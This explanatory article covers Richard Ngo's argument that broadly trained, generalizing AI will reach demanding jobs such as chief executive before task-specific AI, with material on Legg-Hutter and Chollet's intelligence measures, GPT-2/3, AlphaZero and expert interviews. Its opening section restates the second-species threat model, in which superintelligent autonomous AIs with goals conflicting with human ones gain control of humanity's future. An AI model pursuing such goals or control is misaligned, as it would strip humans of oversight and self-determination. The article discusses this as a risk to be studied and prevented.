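# Generalization-based and task-based routes to superhuman general AI

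## The claim and the argument it belongs to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match human performance across a wide range of tasks, rather than at a single task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, distinguishes two ways developers might build it. In the task-based approach, they train AI for each task in turn until few tasks remain. In the generalization-based approach, they train AI broadly and rely on it to apply what it has learned to tasks that nobody trained it for. Ngo expected the generalization-based approach to reach the most demanding jobs first. His main example is running a company, because there are too few chief executives, and their decisions depend on too many aspects of the world, for anyone to train an AI on the job directly.

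The distinction is part of what Ngo calls the second-species argument, which has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and their development will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future. Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of this outcome unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He uses the distinction between the two routes to support the first premise.

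"Much more intelligent" is a high bar here, because Ngo counts an AI as superintelligent only if it does better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally without help from other advanced AI. He is still more confident in this premise than in the other three. The introduction to *AGI safety from first principles* mentions only how intelligent the AIs will be, but in the conclusion the premise is that they will be much better than humans at "using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world". A large collection of specialized systems that together outperformed humanity at every task would satisfy the first wording but might well fail the second.

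### Intelligence as breadth of performance

Ngo starts by defining intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, a definition he credits to the computer scientist Shane Legg. The original wording, in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is a little different: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter arrived at it by collecting psychologists' definitions and keeping what most of them shared. Nearly all described an individual dealing with an environment, and most implied a goal and situations that the individual could not fully anticipate.

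Legg and Hutter then gave the definition a mathematical form. In each round, an agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well things are going. The agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect, V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), where E is the expected value and each r is the reward in one round. They admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1 and whose behavior a computer could in principle simulate. Infinitely many environments remain, so a plain average of the scores is impossible. Legg and Hutter instead give simpler environments more weight.

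When a reader asked why his definition differed from Legg and Hutter's, Ngo replied that he wanted his to be accessible to people with no background in the field. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, the environment includes the reward, so each environment contains a goal and amounts to a task. The environment also includes the agent's body. Ngo added the word "cognitive" so that nobody would mistake a physically stronger agent for a more intelligent one.

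Both versions define intelligence by results. Under Ngo's wording, a machine with thousands of separately trained skills could rate as highly as one that worked out each task afresh. Legg and Hutter had the second kind of ability more in mind. They attributed the ability to handle a hard problem immediately to experience, and reserved the word "intelligence" for adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows. In their chess example, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it. In the same exchange with his reader, Ngo agreed that a definition based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful than one based on behavior. His two approaches partly do this, since they classify AIs by how they came to perform well.

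### The two approaches

In the task-based approach, developers optimize an AI specifically for each of the many tasks it does well. An AI built through the generalization-based approach can understand new tasks with little or no training on them, because it generalizes from previous experience. The number of tasks an AI can do does not distinguish the two approaches. Ngo treats them as regions of a spectrum.

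Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity. Electricity is a powerful and general technology, but people had to design the lamp, the motor and the telegraph one by one. Similarly, a single computer can process any input, but programmers have to write each piece of software. The analogy is more about the work each application requires than about limits on what the approach can achieve. Electricity did eventually reach most of the economy, and Eric Drexler, whose work Ngo cites, expects task-based AI to scale to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo doubts that it will.

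*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) gives a compact way to write the difference between the two approaches. The paper introduces GPT-2, one of the language models Ngo uses as an example of the generalization-based approach. It describes learning a single task as estimating p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. For a translation program, the input is an English sentence and the outputs are French ones. The formula omits the task because the choice of training data has already fixed it. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), since the same English sentence should yield a translation, a summary or a judgment of its tone, depending on what the user wants. Ordinary language is a convenient way to specify the task.

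Developers can try to build such a system by making a dataset for every task. Radford and colleagues thought this would be very hard to keep up. Machine learning systems needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalize well. If learning to handle new tasks works the same way, each task counts as only one example, so a system may need hundreds to thousands of tasks. The two most ambitious efforts they knew of had combined 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and training objective. They proposed training instead on a very large and varied body of text in which people already happen to demonstrate many tasks, for instance by quoting a French phrase and then translating it.

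OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both learned to predict the next word of a text, and could then attempt translation or question answering without training aimed at those tasks. Ngo sees this as a case of cognitive skills, here a grasp of the syntax and meaning of language, carrying over to tasks outside the training objective.

### The vocabulary of training

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, give the example of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, as in "I like ___ sprouts". After each guess, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more probable. Because the text already contains the answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can use far more data than they could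 afford to annotate by hand. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a variant in which the missing word is always the next one.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and changes the weights again. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, describes fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews, after which it could write reviews for a given star rating and product category. Fine-tuning works as well as it does because of transfer, which means that training on one task improves performance on another. The model does not have to learn English from the reviews, but it still needs data for the new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples.

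Zero-shot and few-shot use do not change the model's weights. The user puts the task into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a translation exercise, which *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints. The zero-shot prompt consists of the instruction "Translate English to French:" and the word "cheese", followed by an arrow for the model to continue from. The few-shot prompt adds solved examples between the instruction and "cheese", such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer" and "peppermint" with "menthe poivrée". A prompt with one solved example is called one-shot. Few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 experiments usually contained between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit.

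Brown and colleagues place these settings on a scale according to how much task-specific data each requires, with fine-tuning at one end and zero-shot use at the other. This scale is close to the spectrum Ngo had in mind, but a model that succeeds from a few examples may be either learning a new task on the spot or recognizing one that appeared many times in its pretraining data. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave this open. If the model is only recognizing the task, a good few-shot score is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems.

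Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of examples of correct answers. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses, before they land, how many will be heads. A correct guess wins the coins and a wrong one wins nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so a learner that repeats whatever has paid best will settle on guessing one. If the coins favor heads strongly enough, the same learner will come to guess two. Nobody has to explain the rule or know in advance which guess is best. People train animals in the same way, with food as the reward. The method suits any task in which a program can compute the reward, such as a game, where the final score can be the reward.

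A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. For example, Google built BERT into its search engine, and other developers fine-tuned it for their own tasks. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished but serves as a common base for many task-specific models. Foundation models therefore do not fit entirely on either side of Ngo's distinction. Their pretraining is general, but when each use requires separate fine-tuning, developers still do some of the per-task work described in the electricity analogy.

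### AI in 2020

When Ngo wrote, the best-known successes of AI came from agents trained by reinforcement learning on one game each. These agents reached professional or superhuman level at Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 through enormous amounts of practice, sometimes billions of training steps. Outside games, developers mostly collected examples of correct behavior for one task, trained a system to imitate them and tested it on similar examples. Radford and colleagues called the resulting systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and suspected that the common practice of training on single tasks was a major reason they generalized so poorly.

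Language models had begun to show a different pattern, picking up many tasks without mastering them. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and had learned from the text of about 8 million web pages; GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Ngo credited GPT-2 with state-of-the-art results on many language tasks, but OpenAI claimed records mainly for predicting text, and described the model's scores in question answering, summarization and translation as far below the best. Observers were struck that a model with no training for these tasks could do them at all. A reader in 2020 thus had two kinds of AI to extrapolate from, one very strong but narrow, the other broad but mostly mediocre, and Ngo's claim in effect favors the second as the route to superhuman general AI.

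Broad systems have since become the center of the field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of serving one function or domain. Like Legg's definition, this one is based on results, so an AI could meet it by either route. The report attributes earlier gains largely to bigger models and more data, and recent ones increasingly to post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, and to extra computation when a model is used. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and to that extent it resembles the training of the older game-playing systems. The success of current models does not by itself show that Ngo was right, because some of it may come from direct training on the tasks in question.

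His claim raises three questions. The first is what the evidence available in 2020 supported, since it came from language tasks and the single case of human evolution, while the prediction was about chief executives and scientists. The second, about the logic of the second-species argument, is whether people would still build AIs much more intelligent than humans if transfer turned out to be weak and specialized systems had to do most of the work. The third is how far skills have carried over to tasks outside training in the models built since GPT-3.

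## What counts as generalizing rather than being trained for a task

There is no sharp line between generalizing and being trained for a task. Even a program trained only to tell cats from dogs in photographs has to apply what it learned to pictures that weren't in its training data. Ngo describes the task-based and generalization-based approaches as parts of a spectrum, mainly because people divide the world into tasks somewhat arbitrarily.

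Ngo's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but Ngo writes that it was tested against humans, who use different strategies. Playing itself and playing a human could count as one task, or as two tasks, in which case AlphaZero generalized from the first to the second. Ngo thinks the choice matters little because the two are so similar.

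The matches that established AlphaZero's strength were actually against other programs. In chess it played Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, and won 28 of 100 games and lost none, according to *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020). Ngo's point still holds, because Stockfish works very differently from AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000.

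AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one neural network design could play all three games. The learning method was general enough to work for all three, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each, so each copy played only one game and practice at chess did not improve AlphaZero's Go.

Driving is harder to classify. Ngo treats it as a single task with plenty of data, and is confident that the task-based approach will produce superhuman self-driving cars first. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses a fully self-driving car as an example of broad generalization, because its developers cannot foresee every situation it will meet. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the difference between them is how much variety a single task can include.

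### Whether general intelligence is all or nothing

Some AI safety researchers think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, rather than having it by degrees. They compare general intelligence to Turing completeness. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, while a machine that falls just short cannot. Similarly, they argue, a mind either can form new concepts for any situation and plan with them, or is limited to the concepts it already has. On this view, a language model might have enough concepts to handle almost any prompt and still lack general intelligence.

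The comparison with Turing completeness has a weakness. Very simple machines are Turing complete, and ordinary computers have been for decades without being intelligent. If general intelligence has a similar threshold, crossing it might make little immediate difference to what a mind can do. People who believe in the threshold accept that an AI just past it could be weak at first. This makes their view hard to test, because an observer could not easily tell such an AI from one just short of the threshold.

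Chollet argues that general intelligence is not binary, and that even human intelligence is general only within a certain scope. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest computer methods. The two problems look alike, but only finding short routes resembles something our ancestors had to do.

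Ngo's distinction can hold either way, because it concerns how much experience a system needs before it can do a new task, which is a matter of degree even if a sudden internal change reduces it. He disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on risks from advanced AI, about how general a system must be to solve particular problems. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, an exchange from 2021, Ngo argued that AI had met several grand challenges with systems far less general than people had expected. He thought this would continue until after AIs were superhuman at programming, proving theorems and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ends. He was less willing to accept that an AI might design advanced nanomachinery before then, which he called a different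 order of problem.

### Whose effort counts

Shlegeris, Gleave and Graves, who commented on a draft of Ngo's report, asked him what "task-specific training" includes. Shlegeris asked whether reading about a task and practicing it count as training. If they do, people also need training for most jobs, and a new chief executive gets some by reading the company's accounts.

Gleave imagined narrow AIs that could quickly train other narrow AIs. Each new task would get its own specialist, but from the outside, together they might look like one system that learns new tasks easily. If this worked well enough, it might do much of what Ngo expects from a general AI. Graves proposed that an approach is more task-based the more work people have to do for each task.

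Ngo answered that the distinction depends on how much experience the agent itself needs. If a new AI starts with a copy of its parent's weights, he counts the benefit as generalization. By this test, Gleave's specialists are generalizing if they inherit their parent's weights and need ten attempts, but they are task-based if each one starts from nothing and practices a million times, even if the practice takes only an afternoon and involves no human.

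Graves's proposal is closer to Ngo's own analogy with electricity, but Ngo's answer fits his main argument better. For chief executives, the scarce resource is experience to learn from, no matter how many engineers a company hires.

Counting only the agent's experience can misclassify programs that do not learn. Deep Blue needed no practice games to play chess because its programmers had written much of their knowledge of the game into it. It would therefore look like an extreme case of generalization, although it is one of the clearest examples of the task-based approach. Ngo's definition avoids this problem because Deep Blue's programmers optimized it specifically for chess, but any measure of the distinction has to count built-in knowledge as well as practice.

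### What the 101st task costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems are equally good at the same 100 tasks but needed different amounts of data to learn them. One learned each task separately from a million examples. The other learned once from a billion varied examples and then needed ten examples for each task.

| | Separately trained system | Broadly trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for the first 100 tasks | 100,000,000 | 1,000,001,000 |
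| Examples for the 101st task | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Total after 1,000 tasks | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,010,000 |
| Total after 1,001 tasks | 1,001,000,000 | 1,000,010,010 |

A test of the 100 tasks would not distinguish the two systems, and someone who wanted only those tasks should choose separate training, which needs a tenth of the data. The broadly trained system does not need less data overall until the 1,001st task. But if only 50 examples of the 101st task exist, the total no longer matters, because only the broadly trained system can learn that task.

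Measuring training by the human time it takes can give a different result from counting examples. If a person needs ten seconds to label each example, a million examples take nearly 2,800 hours and ten take less than two minutes. If a program can generate and score the examples, as in chess, a million may take no more human time than ten. The billion examples used in broad training may also need very little human labeling if they are ordinary text.

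The separately trained system can even use less compute (the amount of calculation) overall. Suppose it uses one unit of compute for each example it learns from and each time someone uses it, while the broadly trained system is larger and uses 1,000 units. Learning the 101st task then takes a million units with separate training and 10,000 with broad training. After about 991 uses, though, the separately trained system has used less compute in total. A company might sensibly use a specialized model for a task it performs millions of times a day, even if a general model could learn the task almost at once.

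### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet would not conclude from the equal scores on the first 100 tasks that the two systems are equally intelligent. He defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill by writing in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. His simplest example is a large table that stores good responses to situations in a video game. When a new situation comes up, the system uses the response to the most similar stored one. With enough entries, the table could play the game well but would be useless for anything else.

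He makes a similar complaint about OpenAI Five, the program that beat top players at Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it. It also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet's measure therefore controls for three things. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the behavior needed later differs from what would have been enough in training. Leaving out some averaging and a weight for how valuable each task is, a task contributes

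skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Chollet defines these quantities through the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length of S, the shortest program that does the task well enough. H(S | start) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S if it can also draw on the system's starting state. The priors are then

P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] ÷ H(S).

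If S is 1,000 bits long and 800 bits are still missing given the starting state, the priors are 0.2. Experience is measured on the same scale, so practice that supplies 300 bits of relevant new information adds 0.3, for a total of 0.5. If the generalization difficulty is 0.4, the task contributes 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for each unit of skill. A system that needed twice as much experience to reach the same skill at the same difficulty would get 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

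The same method can measure the generalization difficulty from one task to another as H(S₂ | S₁) ÷ H(S₂), the fraction of the second solution that the first one does not supply. With this measure, it matters less how we divide activities into tasks. A program that can beat AlphaZero at chess needs little or no change to beat Stockfish, so the difficulty is near 0 whether we count these as one task or two. The difficulty of going from chess to running a company would be near 1, because a chess program supplies almost nothing that a chief executive needs. These are rough judgments, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet's practical suggestion was ARC, a set of unfamiliar grid puzzles with about three worked examples each, for which developers could not simply generate more training data.

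Chollet and Ngo disagree about broad pretraining. In Chollet's formal setup, a system starts every task with only its built-in priors, though he notes that the setup could be extended to systems that learn continuously. When a pretrained model faces a new task in this setup, any relevant knowledge from pretraining counts as priors and lowers its score. For Ngo, using that knowledge is what makes the model's success a case of generalization. A model could therefore be an excellent example of Ngo's approach and still be unintelligent by Chollet's measure. Ngo's test is more useful for predicting which jobs an AI will be able to do, since an employer does not care how much it had read beforehand, while Chollet's is better for predicting how it would cope where its earlier training is of little help.

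### Three angles on generality

Ngo described generality more broadly in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He gave three ways to think about it: handling a wide range of environments, learning a new task from only a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He thought these were connected because a system facing a wide range of environments, little data or a long time horizon has to "get more out of less". In a narrow domain, it can instead memorize rules of thumb or store all the information it needs in its weights.

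Breadth is the weakest evidence of the three. The separately trained system in the example covers 100 tasks, and with enough data its developers could extend it to 1,000 without making it any better at learning. Learning from a few examples is stronger evidence, provided the task was not already in the training data. Long projects also make memorization difficult, because the possible situations multiply. Ten options at each step produce a million possible sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve. A chief executive's job requires all three at once, which is partly why Ngo chose it.

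### Transfer without text

Ngo's argument depends only on the claim that general ability comes through transfer. Another claim people make about general AI is that this transfer comes from pretraining on text. The two are easy to confuse because Ngo's main machine examples are GPT-2 and GPT-3.

His example of how to create an AI chief executive starts with reinforcement learning rather than text prediction, training an agent to follow instructions in a simulated world. The simulation might be very different from a real company, but the agent could learn to plan and to learn quickly, and then adapt to real tasks with little further training. He compares this to human evolution, which took place in an environment without companies and still produced people who can run them. Two years later, he told Filan that he expected both reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning, which includes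 predicting the next word, to remain important.

Evidence can therefore support or undermine one claim without affecting the other. If language models stopped improving because developers ran out of text, that would count against relying on text, but agents might still acquire general skills in simulations. A language model that only recognized tasks from its training text would show that a large collection of text is valuable, but it would not be good evidence of transfer. An agent that learned in games and then did well at office work would be strong evidence of transfer, even if it had never been trained on text.

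### Some hard cases

A fine-tuned foundation model's place on the spectrum depends on how much fine-tuning it needed. If a pretrained model needs 50 examples to learn to sort legal documents, and the same model without pretraining would need 100,000, nearly all of its ability comes from transfer. If the pretrained model needs 80,000, pretraining has helped only a little and the result is mostly task-based. Someone would have to train both versions and compare them to find the difference, because it can't be seen in the finished model alone.

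A model that reads a manual before starting a task raises the machine version of Shlegeris's question. It is generalizing by Ngo's test, because it needs very little experience and relies on reading and reasoning skills it acquired elsewhere. It gets less credit on Chollet's measure, which counts relevant information instead of attempts, because a good manual contains a lot of relevant information. A ten-page guide to winning a game might supply as much as thousands of practice games. The model has to work out much more for itself if the manual only explains how the equipment works than if it lists every step. Following listed steps is a useful general skill, but it is not the same as working out what to do.

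The hardest case to classify is a model that has practiced in thousands of environments, which are simulated settings where the model acts and a program scores the result. This may be broad training, or it may be thousands of instances of training for a task. The answer depends on what the model does next. Chollet points out that testing an agent on new levels of a game it has practiced shows only that it can handle new examples of a familiar task. The developers' knowledge also matters. If they expect a test of booking flights and build hundreds of imitation travel websites, they have prepared the model for that task even if it has never seen the test website. Chollet calls for tests that neither the system nor its developers know in advance. If a model that has practiced only on software projects completes another one, its success may come from direct training. Successfully negotiating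 a contract after one or two attempts would be much better evidence of generalization.

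## The 2020 argument that transfer would reach the hardest jobs first

Ngo made his argument in a few paragraphs of ordinary prose. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it looks like this:

1. Training an AI directly for a job takes a large amount of data or practice.
2. Some important jobs, such as those of chief executives, policymakers and scientists who reshape their fields, offer little of either, and nobody can simulate them well.
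3. People do these jobs by reusing skills they learned on other tasks.
4. Artificial training can produce skills that an AI can reuse in the same way.
5. Therefore, AIs that generalize will do these jobs before AIs trained directly for them can.

The conclusion is only about which comes first. Direct training might still work for every job in the end.

### Why it is hard to train a chief executive directly

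A chief executive's tasks include setting the company's strategy, deciding whom to hire and writing speeches. Some of these tasks, such as writing speeches, leave plenty of records. But whether a speech is good depends on the company's industry, size, location and culture, on its relations with competitors and governments, and on how all of these will change over the next few decades. A promise of rapid expansion might encourage the staff of a young software company but alarm those of a bank that has just survived a crisis. Ngo thinks it is virtually impossible to generate large amounts of training data by simulating all these conditions.

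Simulating a business is hard partly because there are so many possible situations, and partly because nobody can write down exact rules for how competitors and customers will respond to a price change. Go also has far more positions than any computer could examine, but AlphaZero could still master it because a program can use Go's few exact rules to calculate the result of every move and the winner of every game. If a business simulator gets the responses wrong, the agent learns the mistakes. For example, an agent whose simulated customers never leave will learn to keep raising prices.

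Real companies offer too little data to make up for this. Even if developers had complete records of 100,000 chief executives who each made one major decision a week for ten years, they would have only 52 million decisions. Ngo points out that reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks. The records would also cover only the outcomes of decisions the executives made, whereas a program practicing chess can go back to a position and try a different move.

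Results are even scarcer than decisions. In *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, about a founder who finds out only after ten years whether her business has succeeded. Karpathy explained that in reinforcement learning, a model might make 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. To learn this way, the founder would need 100 ten-year attempts at the same business, or 1,000 years, for a single round of learning. Karpathy thinks people instead review which parts of their work went well.

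Earlier signals could reduce the problem. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, an AI researcher, describes a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result arrives. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A chief executive can watch sales and resignations, but these signals are less reliable, and knowing when to trust them is a large part of the job. For example, a company can raise its profits for a year by neglecting research it will need over the next ten.

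Ngo's other examples are short of data for somewhat different reasons. There are many entrepreneurs, but each sees few businesses through to the end. A scientist who reshapes a field does something not found in earlier examples, so even a complete record of past breakthroughs might be poor preparation for the next one.

Some results are also hard to check. In Patel's *Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His small fundamental doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He is almost certain that AI will manage these too, because he already sees models transferring skills from tasks with verifiable results. Amodei therefore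 relies on transfer for the hardest part of his forecast, as Ngo did.

Ngo concedes that direct training might work with an enormous research and engineering effort, perhaps with help from other task-based AIs. For instance, developers might combine separate AIs that predict customers, competitors and regulators into a better simulator, or split the job among many specialized services. But he expects general systems to arrive well before such an effort becomes possible.

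Better learning methods could also weaken the argument. Reinforcement learning in 2020 needed billions of steps, but later methods may need fewer. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of the field, and his former student Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* for agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. If such an agent could learn to run a company in a few months on the job, with no broad training beforehand, the shortage of data would no longer favor generalization. More likely, the agent would use skills it had learned earlier, which Ngo would count as generalizing.

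### The human precedent

Ngo cites humans as evidence that an agent can do these jobs with little direct training. In his comparison, evolution trained our ancestors to learn quickly, perceive, move, and deal with one another. Childhood then refined these skills and added language and detailed knowledge of modern society. Almost none of this training was practice at the work adults do for a living.

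Ngo gives much of the credit to abstraction, the ability to find the structure that different situations share. For example, a manager who has seen one slow cashier hold up a line of customers can recognize the same problem when one slow machine holds up a factory. Communication then lets other people use the idea without repeating the experience. Ngo thinks this is why humans can make great progress in years or decades, without waiting for evolution to adapt them.

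In his interview with Filan, he added that much high-level thought works by drawing connections between domains, as when mathematicians picture numbers as objects. He regards this as a type of pattern recognition. Some explicit reasoning is also needed, but he doubts that it requires a new neural network design.

Biologists use the term exaptation for a similar kind of reuse, in which a trait that evolved for one function comes to serve another. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. The comparison makes Ngo's claim less surprising, but biologists recognize exaptations in hindsight, so it does not help developers predict which skills will carry over from a particular kind of training.

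The human case is more impressive than the feather in one respect. Once feathers began to help with flight, natural selection reshaped them for it over millions of years. Large companies have existed for only a few centuries, so the people who run them have to rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

Chief executives get relevant practice earlier in their careers. Someone who has worked 2,000 hours a year for 30 years, and made one useful decision every hour, has made 60,000 decisions. Even if all of them count as direct training, that is a tiny amount by the standards of reinforcement learning, where a billion training steps would be more than 16,000 times as many. But we do not know how well people do the job compared with how well it could be done. If even good executives make many avoidable mistakes, an AI could match them with less skill, however its developers trained it.

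It is also unclear how different running a company is from what our ancestors did. Sutskever points out that people may see and move well because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build in useful knowledge. That explanation works poorly for mathematics and programming, which are too recent, so he concludes that people are probably better learners in some fundamental way. Ngo told Filan that humans have a strong advantage at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, but are not very specialized for mathematical research or economics.

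Some of a chief executive's work, such as reading accounts, has no ancestral equivalent, but winning allies and judging whom to trust surely do. Mathematics is therefore the clearest human example of transfer, and Ngo thought direct training might automate most of its tasks. The chief executive's job, which he uses to show the limits of direct training, may depend more on abilities that evolution selected for similar tasks. This doesn't make the job easier to simulate, but an AI without those abilities may have to generalize further than a human does.

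### Whether general intelligence needed human ancestry

General intelligence may have arisen in humans only because of something particular about our ancestors or our brains. Ngo mentions the hypothesis of a social arms race, in which people gain by understanding and outwitting one another, so each increase in social intelligence makes further increases more valuable. This competition may have been necessary to make people socially intelligent enough to pass on culture on a large scale. AIs face no such competition when they are trained on text or single-player games.

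Ngo replies that developers could recreate most features of this kind. For example, they could put many learning agents in one simulated world and let them compete and cooperate. Quantum effects in neurons would be much harder to simulate, but he thinks conditions in the brain are too messy for intelligence to depend on them.

Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* suggests why developers might not have to repeat the process. Early humans had no incentive to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no incentive to listen if nobody was sharing, so culture was slow to start. An AI can learn from existing culture. If the main effect of the arms race was to make culture possible, training on human writing gives the AI much of the benefit without the competition.

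Emotion may be another essential human feature. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever takes this as a hint that emotions are part of a value function that evolution built into people. An AI without an equivalent might do well on tests but fail as a chief executive. Sutskever thinks training on text could supply one, though he does not find this obvious. He also thinks emotions are simple enough that researchers might map them, which would make them easier to recreate if training on text was not enough.

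As Ngo intends, these replies make it likely that artificial general intelligence is possible, but they are weaker evidence about when developers will achieve it. Simulating a society of competing agents could take a huge amount of computation. Sutskever also thinks human neurons might do more computing than people assume, which would make them harder to match. If developers can recreate a feature only with a huge amount of computation, the generalization-based approach could still work, but direct training would have more time to catch up.

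### Whether training on text resembles evolution or childhood

Byrnes raises a different objection. He accepts that human abilities transfer but denies that evolution is a good model of how developers train AI. He points out that evolution had to discover the brain's learning method from scratch, whereas engineers write the learning methods of AI themselves. In the analogy he prefers, the engineers correspond to evolution, the program's code to the human genome, training to learning within a lifetime, and the trained model to the adult.

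He supports this with the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed generations of aircraft and keep the ones that flew best. Byrnes also argues that automated search is best for finding programs that are complicated but need little computation, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning methods, by contrast, follow fairly simple principles and can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

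If Byrnes is right, half of Ngo's precedent still holds, because children do not practice running companies and what they learn has to transfer to adult work. But Byrnes also thinks that people, unlike GPT-3, keep revising what they know while they think, so what they learn in the first half of a problem can change how they approach the second. GPT-3 stops updating its weights when training ends. Even with a good general education, a chief executive who could not build on last month's discoveries would be at a serious disadvantage.

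Karpathy agrees that developers are not repeating evolution. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which he attributes to evolution rather than learning. Language models instead learn by imitating what people have put on the internet, so he compares them to ghosts rather than animals. Still, he calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is the practical way to get to a starting point from which other kinds of learning can work.

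Patel objected that evolution gives us a way of finding knowledge but very little of the knowledge itself, because the three gigabytes of information in human DNA cannot specify every connection in the brain, whereas a pretrained model starts with many facts. Karpathy partly agreed. He said that pretraining gives a model knowledge and also develops internal procedures for solving problems and for learning from its prompt. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back by making them rely on memorized facts, so he would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

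Ngo's argument depends mostly on those procedures. Facts from the internet help an AI run a company, but they are not enough for it to decide what to do in a situation that nobody has written about. A model whose ability consists mainly of remembered facts may therefore fail in the jobs that Ngo expected general systems to reach first.

Patel also compared how much information models keep from pretraining and from a prompt. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The version with 70 billion weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per training token in those weights. While the model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, or some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what the weights hold to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what the model stores from the prompt to working memory. This suggests that a general model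 would do better as a chief executive with the company's documents in its prompt than if it had only seen them in training.

Amodei places pretraining between evolution and human learning. A language model starts with random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, so the model has to learn some of what evolution gave the baby. Sutskever thinks pretraining is an attempt to fill the roles of both evolution and childhood but has no real human equivalent, partly because it uses so much data. A 15-year-old, he says, has seen a tiny fraction of that data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

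Whether we compare pretraining to evolution or to childhood affects how well we should expect models to do in jobs with little data. If it is like evolution, the enormous amount of text it requires is not worrying, because developers pretrain a model once and it may still learn new work quickly afterward. If it is like childhood, needing trillions of words is a sign that models learn slowly and will also do poorly at jobs that offer few examples. Amodei partly takes the first view because he finds models very good at learning from long prompts. Patel asked him why, then, companies were building so many training environments for particular office software. Amodei replied that Anthropic wanted the models to generalize from such environments and was not trying to cover every skill.

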